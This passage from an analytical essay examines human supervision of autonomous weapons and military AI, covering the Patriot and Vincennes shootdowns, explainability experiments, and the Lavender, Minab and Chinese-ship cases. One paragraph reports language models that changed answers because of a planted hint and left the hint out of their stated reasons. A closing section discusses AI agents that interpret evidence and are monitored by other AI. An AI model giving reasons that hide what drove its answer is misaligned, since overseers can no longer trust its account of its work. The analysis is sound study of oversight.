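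Another possible explanation is that the crew looked up the wrong aircraft. According to one reconstruction, Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and assigned its old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Crew members who asked for the old number would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Others think the crew mistook the decreasing distance to the airliner for its altitude.

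The crew were operating Aegis, one of the Navy's most sophisticated systems, but Ding writes that they had limited experience of using it under high stress. He cites a *Newsweek* investigation in which a fellow officer said that the tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. Tests of the system had also been predictable. Threats came from a known area, and crews could often tell when a test attack was about to begin. An operator could have done well in many such tests without having to tell an airliner from a fighter in a confused situation.

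Ding doubts that even the most experienced crew would have coped with Aegis in combat. He may be right, but this is a judgement about one case, and nobody can test it by rerunning those four minutes with a more experienced crew.

### Trusting too much and too little

The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew acted against correct readings. Telling crews in general to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the airliner, and it could have made it easier for the Vincennes crew to disregard Aegis's readings. Telling crews to trust the machine more could have made it easier for the Patriot crew to accept the wrong classification.

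Each crew needed a quick way to check one fact. A working link to other units might have shown the Patriot crew that a friendly jet was due, and the Vincennes crew might have needed only an arrow beside the altitude to show whether the plane was climbing or descending. Experience is a poor substitute for either. A veteran in the Patriot battery would have seen the same symbol, received no transponder reply and had the same poor radio connection.

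That veteran's one advantage might have been knowing that Patriots sometimes mistook aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Ding thinks that more experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because the crew had so little time and information. But the British board found that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Someone who knew about this fault would have had a reason to wait for part of that minute, though waiting would also have been dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew.

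### The less you do, the less you can do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job partly because people do it unreliably, then leave a person to step in when the automation fails. But that person no longer does the everyday work that would have built and maintained the necessary skills, and the cases left to them are the hardest. Bainbridge pointed out that the most reliable machines, which rarely need help, may require the most operator training.

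An autonomous weapon's supervisor may see too few wrongful choices to learn much from experience. Suppose ten supervisors share 1,000 attacks a year, and 1% of the weapon's choices are wrongful. Each supervisor will see about one wrongful choice a year. If engineers improve the weapon so that it makes a tenth as many wrongful choices, each supervisor will see about one every ten years, which is longer than most people would stay in the job. Supervisors may learn even less than this suggests, because they often won't find out afterwards whether an attack they allowed was wrongful.

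Hawley describes a longer-term loss of basic skills, in addition to the slow reactions that come from passive watching. He says this loss has become a significant problem among pilots who rely too much on automated flight controls. His summary of research from several fields makes it reasonable to expect supervisors' skills to fade too, but he gives no figures for how quickly Patriot operators lose theirs.

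Supervisors of new weapons could be worse off than those pilots. A pilot has learned to fly by hand and can switch the autopilot off to practise. Someone whose first job is to supervise an autonomous drone may never have chosen a target unaided, so they may have no old skill to restore. An armed force could partly fix this by having supervisors sometimes run the weapon in a mode that requires their approval for each attack.

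A simulator can expose a supervisor to years' worth of the weapon's mistakes in an afternoon. The Defense Science Board task force recommended that Patriot simulations include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises" (Hawley 2007). But Hawley thinks it is hard to use simulators to prepare people for extreme situations, where skilled intervention matters most. Bainbridge had already pointed out that simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults.

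Events after 2003 fit that concern. The Army added the known errors to its training, yet similar incidents continued to occur in operational tests, especially when unscripted events put operators in situations they hadn't trained for. This suggests that rehearsing past mistakes is not enough, though it isn't a controlled comparison, and crews might have done even worse without the new exercises. Hawley recommends "tough cases" that stretch trainees' understanding of the system, so that they learn when to trust it and when to check it more closely.

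He also cites organisations that seem to stay alert for years, including air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, so routine doesn't have to produce complacency. But in his view Patriot units had not reached that standard, and several of the organisations he cites had to develop their own subcultures, often at odds with the larger institutions around them.

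In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examine air defence more broadly, including both the Patriot and the Vincennes. They argue that decades of automation have turned crews into passive supervisors who often lack the understanding of the system, the awareness of the situation and the time they would need to question its choice of target. Their argument draws heavily on well-known disasters. These are good evidence of how supervision fails, but not of how often it succeeds, because a crew that stops a wrongful engagement may never appear in any public record.

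### An argument from combat

Ray Ramos, a former leader of a US Army Ranger platoon, thinks combat requires a kind of judgement that machines don't have. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

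Ramos still wants a person to decide, though he accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers use context, behaviour and social cues to work out which, while a computer only compares pixels with statistical patterns. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground.

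The story supports his view of computers as assistants better than his view of human judgement. He had an elite unit and several sources that agreed, but still made the wrong decision. The sources may not have been independent, because people who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see an enemy when something moves. A supervisor who has already seen the machine's label could be biased in the same way.

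His confidence about the sky also fits poorly with the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns, which both happened in the air. Hawley describes the Patriot's airspace as cluttered and ambiguous, and in 2003 it was full of friendly aircraft.

Ramos's testimony is credible evidence that a well-equipped, experienced leader can make this mistake, particularly because he is admitting his own. He can also describe cues that an engineer might never think of. But his story can't show how often soldiers read such scenes correctly, or whether software would do better. The former Navy fighter pilot who wrote the Technology and Society essay drew a different lesson, concluding that people under time pressure and overloaded with information are far from having meaningful control, and preferred to concentrate on certifying weapons and targets beforehand.

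Ramos was also on the mountain with his platoon. He could hear the unease in his squad leaders' voices, which a supervisor watching a drone's video from far away could not. A veteran supervisor may still be better than a novice at guessing why a child is crouching by the road, but would have to learn the drone's faults from scratch, and perhaps again after the next software update.

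## What can the supervisor see of the machine's reasons?

A supervisor can usually see what a weapon has chosen to attack, but very little about why it chose that target. Designers can add confidence scores, highlighted pictures and written reasons to the display. In experiments, these additions have often made people trust a machine more without helping them catch more of its mistakes. They help most when people can check them against a source other than the machine.

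### Why a classifier can't state its grounds

A close-in gun follows rules that engineers wrote, such as limits on an object's speed and heading, so an engineer can work out why it fired. Wood (2024) notes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that many autonomous weapons work like this and contain little or no AI. The supervisor still has to know how the rules can go wrong, which the Patriot crews' training had left out.

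To build a learned classifier, engineers give a program thousands of pictures with labels such as "launcher" or "lorry". A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. The program then uses a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a score for each label when it is given a new picture. Nobody writes rules for telling the labels apart, so the program contains no line such as "long tube on a lorry, therefore launcher".

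An engineer could print out every number and every step of the machine's calculation, but the printout wouldn't help anyone decide whether the tube is a drainpipe. An explanation short enough to read has to leave out nearly all of the calculation, possibly including the part that mattered. That is why people call such software opaque, or a "black box".

### Knowing what it will do and knowing why

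*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes two qualities we might want in military AI, predictability and understandability. A system is predictable if it does what we expect, and understandable if it does so for intelligible reasons. A drone that always mistakes farm trailers for launchers after rain is predictable, even if nobody knows why it does this.

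Prediction has limits too. Wood quotes Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps tunnels. However reliable the drone is, its operators can't predict exactly what it will do, because they don't know what it will find. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers, and that we should ask whether we can predict what the drone will do in a given situation. The answer can change from place to place. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) write in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that neither quality is fixed or universally measurable, because both depend partly on the surroundings and the user.

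Wood argues that the people who use a weapon need predictability far more than explanations, which mainly help engineers design it and find faults. He compares opaque AI to animals in combat roles, whose handlers can work with them without a full explanation of their behaviour. His argument is persuasive for the decision to switch the weapon on, but a supervisor deciding whether to veto also needs evidence about the particular case.

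So to use a veto well, a supervisor must be able to predict what the machine will do and see the target clearly. The machine's reasons also help if they would look different when the machine was wrong. For example, a supervisor who learned that a drone had picked out a lorry by its heat, and could see a bonfire beside it, would have good reason to veto the attack.

### The picture and the label

The raw image is the only usual display that doesn't already contain the machine's conclusion. It shows the lorry, but not which of its features affected the classification. It can also mislead, because a drainpipe may look like a launch tube to a person too, and the camera may not be pointing at the school next door. A supervisor who can move the camera can check for both problems. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes studies in which operators of reconnaissance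 drones wanted to "fly the camera" and let the software fly the aircraft.

A label gives the machine's conclusion but not the reasons for it. In the virtual-reality task in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), the aiming mark over an object turned red if the AI had classified it as a target and blue if it had not. A supervisor can do little with a red mark except accept or reject it. A label such as "launcher" is easier to check, because the supervisor can compare the object with what they know of launchers, but they also need to know what else might get that label. The campaign group Article 36 similarly argues that commanders need to know what will fall within a weapon's target profile, including objects that nobody means to hit.

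People may look less carefully once they have the machine's answer. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) asked 142 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. A program recommended a vehicle in half the missions. Two-thirds of the students also saw some of the program's workings, which were not always accurate. The recommendations made the students faster and more accurate overall, but worse at telling whether the workings were right.

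### When 95% means 80%

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the machine is right. For example, 95% of the attacks labelled "95% confident" should be on the right kind of target.

Suppose a weapon gives that label to 1,000 attacks and 200 of them prove to be mistakes, rather than the 50 the label implies. If every mistake is a wrongful attack, and a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a false veto, a supervisor should stop any attack with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being wrongful, as calculated earlier. A 5% risk is below that threshold, so a supervisor who believes the label will let the attacks go ahead unless something else looks wrong. But the real risk is 20%, and letting all 1,000 go ahead does as much harm as 2,000 false vetoes, whereas stopping them all would mean only 800.

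Careful supervision isn't enough to fix this. Suppose the supervisor stops 60% of the wrongful attacks and 10% of the proper ones, as in the earlier examples. Then 80 of the 800 attacks that go ahead are wrongful, or 10%, which is still more than one in eleven. The supervisor ought to suspend the weapon altogether, but has no reason to while the screen shows 95%.

Scores can become miscalibrated when a weapon leaves the conditions in which engineers tested it. UNIDIR warns that autonomous systems may not always perform in real use as they did in testing, because conflict makes it hard to collect suitable data. To check a score, somebody has to find out what the weapon hit, which isn't always possible. Even 20 confirmed results would be informative. A weapon that was right 95% of the time would make four or more mistakes in only about one in 60 batches of 20 attacks, while one that was right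 80% of the time would do so in more than half of them.

Puscas raises a further problem with a display that gives an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target. The operator still has to decide whether 87% is enough, and what else the object could be, such as a tractor or a school bus. If the score comes from an image classifier, it measures only how well the picture fits a category, so a score of 99% for "launcher" doesn't take into account a hospital wall behind the launcher.

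Accurate scores may not help much either. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students a similar vehicle-selection task with a program that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the researchers made sure both figures were correct.

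The students who saw the confidence scores did no better overall. They rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations when the score was moderately high, but only 64% when it was very high. It makes sense to rely more on advice that is more likely to be right, but doing so makes the remaining mistakes harder to catch. If a weapon attacks only when its score is very high, all of its mistaken attacks will be of this harder-to-catch kind.

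Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a more encouraging experiment, in which a program advised pilots on dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw how the program's confidence changed were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many of the pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct.

### Highlighted regions and written reasons

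A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that seem to have mattered most to a classifier. It does this by giving each pixel a value for its importance (*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, 2024). If the map highlights the snow around a vehicle instead of the vehicle, something may well have gone wrong.

However, a map of the important pixels doesn't show how the classifier interpreted them. A patch over the tube would look much the same whether the classifier labelled the tube a launcher or a drainpipe. Wood retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a program produced two maps for one picture of a dog. The map of the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky was remarkably similar to the map of the evidence that it was a transverse flute.

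Saliency maps may also highlight the wrong places. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) cites a comparison in which seven methods all did poorly against human experts on chest X-rays. Engineers can test a map by blurring the highlighted patch and running the classifier again. If the score barely changes, the map probably didn't show what mattered. A related method called LIME changes parts of the input and records how the output changes, but Puscas notes that it is sometimes unreliable. Few supervisors would have time for such tests during an attack, so engineers would have to do them beforehand.

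A language model could add a written rationale, such as "six-wheeled lorry with launch tube, no people nearby". The model produces this sentence as it does any other text, by calculating which words should come next. This process does not guarantee that the sentence describes the calculation that selected the lorry. If a separate classifier made the selection, the language model may have had no access to that calculation.

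Researchers can test a rationale by changing something it doesn't mention. If removing the snow from the picture changes the machine's answer, a rationale that mentioned only the tube was incomplete. In similar tests with written questions, language models have changed their answers because of a planted hint and then left the hint out of their reasons. A model can also give fluent reasons for bad advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a model that recommended non-standard protocols for nonsensical reasons and rarely signalled any uncertainty.

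A rationale can still be useful as a list of things to check. The supervisor can count the wheels and look for people, whether or not those details influenced the machine. But the supervisor may check only what is on the list and miss something it omits, such as a hospital.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation can raise people's trust in a machine whether or not the machine deserves it, so asking people about their trust isn't enough to test an explanation. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* found that explanations increased clinicians' self-reported trust in a model's predictions, and that explanations showing how much each factor had contributed increased it most. A better test is to record people's decisions before and after they see the machine's output, and count how often they change a correct judgement to a wrong one. *Conversational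 versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses measures of this kind to study people who monitor drones for cyberattacks.

Tatasciore and colleagues also varied how much of the program's reasoning the students could see. The fuller display showed which conditions, such as rain, the program had taken into account and how it had calculated each vehicle's score. When the program left something out, the symbol for it was missing from the graph, so a careful student could spot the mistake.

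| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 14% | 9% |
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Time taken for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

If we treat each rejection as a veto, the fuller display cut false vetoes by about a third, so the explanations did more than raise trust. But they hardly changed the share of mistakes that the students caught, even though the evidence was on the screen and the students had up to 25 seconds. An armed force that wanted to prevent wrongful attacks would therefore have gained almost nothing from them.

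Factory workers checking electronic products for faults, such as missing components, benefited more from explanations in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Workers whose AI explained its output found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for those whose AI did not. This is strong evidence that explanations can help people find errors, but a supervisor has to find errors in the machine's own choices rather than in products.

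The workers' task was probably also easier to check, because someone who knows the product can look where a component should be. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* concludes from earlier research that explanations help largely to the extent that they let users verify the output. An explanation that directs a supervisor to a clearly visible tube might therefore help, but one that refers to a blur in a thermal image probably wouldn't.

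The timing of the explanation may matter too. In the simulated ship-steering task in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people used a program's advice better when they had learned beforehand which factors it used. Confidence estimates for each decision did not help. The evidence for the benefit of learning the factors beforehand is weaker because it comes from a comparison with an earlier experiment. Still, a briefing before the watch takes no time during an attack.

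Designers could also have the display show why the weapon's choice might be wrong. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that people over-relied on AI less often when they saw reasons against its answer than when they saw reasons for it. For the lorry, the display might add "could also be a plumber's van: compare tube diameter". This would probably lead to more false vetoes, since the supervisor would see a reason for doubt even when the weapon was right.

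### Overload, alerts and modes

Every extra item on a screen takes time to read, and Puscas warns that some explanation tools may add to an operator's workload in intense fighting. Many of the specialists she draws on think that simplifying the display to reduce this workload only hides the complexity. A single green light is easy to read, but a supervisor can't tell from it whether the designers included a check for ice on the lens.

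Alerts can bring a supervisor's attention back to the screen. Puscas mentions text messages that prompt operators to check the system's status, and a British defence ministry think tank's suggestion that operators search for particular objects or anomalies. An alert about a particular target is harder to get right, because the software can't raise one about a mistake it hasn't detected. Some researchers want systems that can tell the operator "I do not know". This would help with an on-the-loop weapon only if the weapon held its fire until the operator answered.

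Supervisors can also lose track of what mode a system is in. Puscas describes research finding that crashes can happen when drivers of partly automated cars think the car is more automated than it is at that moment. The officer in the second Patriot shootdown made the opposite mistake, treating launchers in automatic mode as if they would wait for another order. Puscas reports recommendations that displays show the current mode and the limits of what the automation can handle. A more direct safeguard for that officer would have been a warning that readying the launchers would cause one to fire.

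### A second source of evidence

A supervisor who relies on the same sensor as the weapon will share some of its mistakes, and better displays can't fix those. In the earlier example, the supervisor caught only 4 of the 40 mistakes caused by misleading thermal images. If a daylight camera raised that to 24, the supervisor would stop 20 more wrongful attacks in every 1,000.

The cheapest way to provide this is to put a second camera on the same drone, but the two cameras would share a viewpoint, the weather and a radio link. A second drone could look from another side, but it would require another aircraft and perhaps another operator. If it flew two kilometres to each target at 100 kilometres an hour, each trip would take 72 seconds. Checking 1,000 targets would take 20 hours of flying, or one hour for each extra wrongful attack prevented.

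If one real launcher in twenty drove away during those 72 seconds, the delay would also let nearly 50 proper targets escape. The check is still clearly worthwhile if a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a missed target. But a ship with a missile half a minute away would have no time for it.

Some separate evidence needs little bandwidth. Over a weak link that carries 100 kilobits per second, a 200-kilobyte photograph takes 16 seconds to arrive, and live video may be impossible. A short message that a friendly jet is due on a certain bearing takes a fraction of a second.

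The second source also has to stay separate until it reaches the supervisor. If software combines both cameras' data into a single label, the supervisor can't see when the two disagree. Adding sources can also make supervision worse. Spazian and colleagues warn that backup measures may make a system more complex or undermine human oversight through automation bias. For example, a supervisor might assume that the second camera would have caught any mistake. Neither camera will show that someone put the wrong building on the target list before the mission.

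Commanders need to decide beforehand what happens if the second source fails. Devitt imagines a drone that normally combines its own visual identification with a human operator and outside intelligence. If the enemy cuts its communications, the drone has only its own camera and software, and she suggests it may have to withdraw. That would be a sensible default for a drone hunting lorries, although it would let the enemy drive the drone off by jamming it. A ship under attack can't withdraw its gun, so its crew may have to rely on the radar alone.

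## What if the error was made before the supervisor looked?

A supervisor with two good cameras and plenty of time can still let a wrongful attack go ahead if the target list is wrong. The cameras will show that the weapon is pointing at the building on the list, but may show nothing to suggest that the building should never have been listed.

### How a guess becomes a target

Suppose an army recorded a building as an ammunition store in 2014, but it is now a clinic. The record goes through several stages before anyone attacks.

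1. Collection. In 2014 an analyst studies photographs of lorries unloading crates and enters "ammunition store". The analyst knows how blurred the photographs were.
2. Fusion. Staff or software combine the entry with newer information, such as a drone's picture of vans outside. The vans are delivering medicine, but beside the words "ammunition store" they look like military traffic.
3. Nomination. A planner proposes the building as a target. It now has coordinates and a reference number, and few people will open the old photographs again.
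4. Ranking. Software places it 40th out of 1,000 targets, because ammunition matters to the enemy.
5. Review. An officer checks that the coordinates match the building, that the bomb suits it, and that the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. The estimate is low, because few civilians visit an ammunition store.

The checks at the last stage would give the same results whether the building was a store or a clinic, so the officer is no more likely to stop one of these wrongful attacks than a proper one. The false entry also makes the estimate of civilian harm wrong, so the proportionality check fails for the same reason as the target check.

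Adding reviewers may not help if they all rely on the same record. If three reviewers each catch 60% of mistakes independently, only about 6% get past all three. But if all three work from the 2014 entry, they can all miss the same mistake, like the guru's followers in Goldman's example. To find it, someone has to go back to the original evidence or get new evidence about the building.

Three recent cases show how this can happen. All three involve decision-support systems, and in each one people, not a weapon, decided to act.

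### Lavender: 20 seconds for each name

Lavender is Israeli software that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups. The main account is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Keating (2026) summarises this account in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writing that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time.

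One officer told *+972* of spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. That would catch some mistakes, since the armed groups' fighters were men. But *+972* also reported that Lavender sometimes marked people who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. If a militant had given his phone to his brother, confirming that the user was a man would not have revealed the mistake.

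The 10% figure reportedly came from the army's own manual check of several hundred names. It covers only errors in marking people, so it leaves out relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on people the software had marked correctly. The 10% error rate is also just above the earlier threshold of about 9% for stopping an attack, which assumed that a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a false veto. On that assumption, an officer who knew only the error rate should have rejected every name until further evidence lowered the risk.

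The Israeli military disputes this account. In 2024 it said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that software brought together intelligence about people, but they disagree about whether it in effect chose the targets and how carefully anyone checked. Officers could spend 20 seconds on a name even under a rule requiring independent examination, so an outsider would need the review records to settle the matter.

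### Minab: a school on an old list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian officials have given higher figures.

In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily found that an American Tomahawk missile hit the school because of a targeting mistake. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the war, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

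The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the two, and satellite pictures began to show public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, passed the building to Central Command with a military label. Officers there used the agency's outdated data to create the strike coordinates.

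Several people had a chance to correct the label, according to reports that rely largely on unnamed sources:

- In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives this account, from a *Los Angeles Times* investigation.
- The platform for developing targets contained alerts telling users to verify old intelligence again. Three sources told CNN that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026).
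- Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But if they had outdated information and no older pictures to compare with current ones, they had little reason for doubt, as Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains.
- Commanders could also have ordered "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It is unclear whether anyone did.

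The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, several years after the fence. The label would then have stayed in place despite at least one picture that contradicted it, and a newer photograph would have helped only if someone had checked whether it still showed a base.

### How old is too old?

The official target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, according to The Decoder. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

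Suppose that 2% of the buildings on a target list change to civilian use each year. After five years, nearly 10% of the entries would be wrong, and after ten years, about 18%. By the same 9% threshold, nobody should attack a building based on a five-year-old entry without looking again. A reviewer could apply that rule without knowing how to read satellite pictures, as long as the screen showed when someone last confirmed the building's use. The date someone last opened or copied the file would be misleading.

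Central Command hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That is one every 86 seconds on average, but each review could have lasted much longer, because many people worked at once and planners had listed some targets well in advance. If rechecking a target took half an hour, 63 analysts could recheck all 1,000 in one eight-hour shift. The New York Times reports that US intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's commands. So the number of targets doesn't by itself explain why nobody caught this error. A building that has stood for decades will usually still be there after the check, though an attacker who waits may lose surprise.

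### Was Maven to blame?

Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Project Maven described earlier. The system combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. It can also suggest targets and rank them. Published accounts differ on its part in the Minab strike.

Investigators considered whether AI was at fault, but officials told The New York Times in March that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources also blamed people. They said the base was a target chosen in advance from a list compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

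Other accounts give the software a larger role in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Decoder says that the language model Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That doesn't establish that Claude suggested the school.

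In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), officials involved in the review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes of the strike. The headline overstates the finding, since AI was only one of the four causes.

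These accounts are largely compatible. People created the false label and failed to correct it, and staff may then have relied on software that quickly carried the label forward. The public evidence is much stronger for the human errors than for the reliance on software. If CNN's sources are right, some of the software even prompted people to check, and they overrode it.

Such mistakes also happen without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

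Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the Minab error, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for software that searches outside the target database, but software that only read the database would have repeated its label.

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has added more publicly available information and tightened its reviews of planned targets. But Maven can't correct the official databases by itself, so a false label may remain there for the next user.

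Eleven days after the strike, Cooper said that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). That may well have been true at Minab, but it did little to protect the school, because whoever made the decision apparently believed the building was part of a base.

### The ship that wasn't carrying nuclear parts

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

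Much of the public information comes from four unnamed sources. According to CNN's report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report, written by an analyst at a special operations command. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying and that Central Command did not immediately comment.

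Brittiney V (2026) reports in *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, a newsletter summary of CNN's report, that the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepted communications, and that the analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report. This would help explain why people believed the claim, since officers tend to take such a report as a sign that someone has checked the facts. The second use of AI would have made the conclusion look checked without adding any new evidence.

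Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources.

This case is the most encouraging of the three because people found the mistake in time, by examining how the report had come about. A better view of the ship would probably not have helped, since the cargo was out of sight. A boarding party could have inspected the cargo, but only after the confrontation the officials needed to avoid.

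Why they looked is not public. If a rule required someone to trace the sources of any report that could lead to a clash with China, the same rule might catch the next mistake, but if they looked only because one officer happened to be curious, the next mistake might be missed. The public knows about this report because somebody caught it, so this case can't show how often false reports get through.

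### What this means for on-the-loop weapons

None of these cases shows an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target. Still, if officers who must approve an attack miss an error in the intelligence, a supervisor who receives the same conclusion will probably miss it too, and the weapon will attack.

But an on-the-loop weapon may depend less on old records. A ship's gun responds to an object its radar is tracking now, and a supervisor with a live camera above Minab might have seen the playground. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced a different kind of error, which engineers had made earlier when they set the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile.

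Commanders will deploy some on-the-loop weapons on false assumptions about a whole area. Suppose a commander warns all civilian vessels to leave a stretch of sea, but the warning never reaches one fishing village. The commander then sends in armed drones that attack any boat they find. A supervisor who was briefed to expect only enemy boats may see a small boat clearly, still let the attack go ahead, and count each further fishing boat as another successful detection.

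A supervisor in that position needs to know which assumptions the mission depends on and what would show them to be false. "Only enemy boats remain, because all six villages acknowledged the warning" is more useful than "All boats are hostile" because it includes a reason the supervisor can check.

### When an agent assembles the evidence

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), the philosopher Davidovic goes further than these cases, arguing that some AI agents would leave later human judgement with almost no effect. She means systems in which a large language model plans a task, uses tools such as databases and sensors, examines the results and decides what to do next. She criticises their use to combine intelligence and manage battles where lives are at stake.

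Her running example is Lattice, Anduril's software for combining data from thousands of sensors. She stresses that there is no public evidence that an agent of this kind runs Lattice. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon's innovation unit has also offered a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

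Davidovic identifies four features that make such agents useful, and argues that each takes something away from people.

| Feature | What the agent can do | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another sensor to look, or decide that it has enough evidence | The choice of when to ask a person |
| Interpretation | Make sense of reports that conflict | The judgement of what the evidence means, and a clear view of how the agent reached it |
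| Goal-directed behaviour | Break an order into smaller tasks and reorder them | Control over what the order means in practice |
| Dynamic memory | Treat a new radar track as a threat because a similar one came before an ambush | A shared background for judging the case |

For example, a commander tells an agent that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks which one. Three cameras have picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and the agent names a truck. Before the commander receives this answer, the agent has chosen which pictures to use, decided what the blue means and judged that it has looked long enough.

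Davidovic proposes a minimum standard for human judgement, that it be a real part of the explanation of why something happened. The reason a weapon hit one target and not another usually lies in the evidence and how it was interpreted. If an agent interpreted the evidence, she argues, a person who approves the result hasn't met the standard.

She considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She accepts that people needn't decide every step, but replies that an agent that keeps changing its plan can end up so far from anyone's intentions that those intentions no longer explain the outcome.

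People could also watch the agent as it works. Davidovic calls this a serious objection, but thinks no person could follow so many decisions in real time. Another AI would have to do the monitoring, and the person would then judge whether that monitor worked, not whether the target was proper. She leaves open whether this could be enough.

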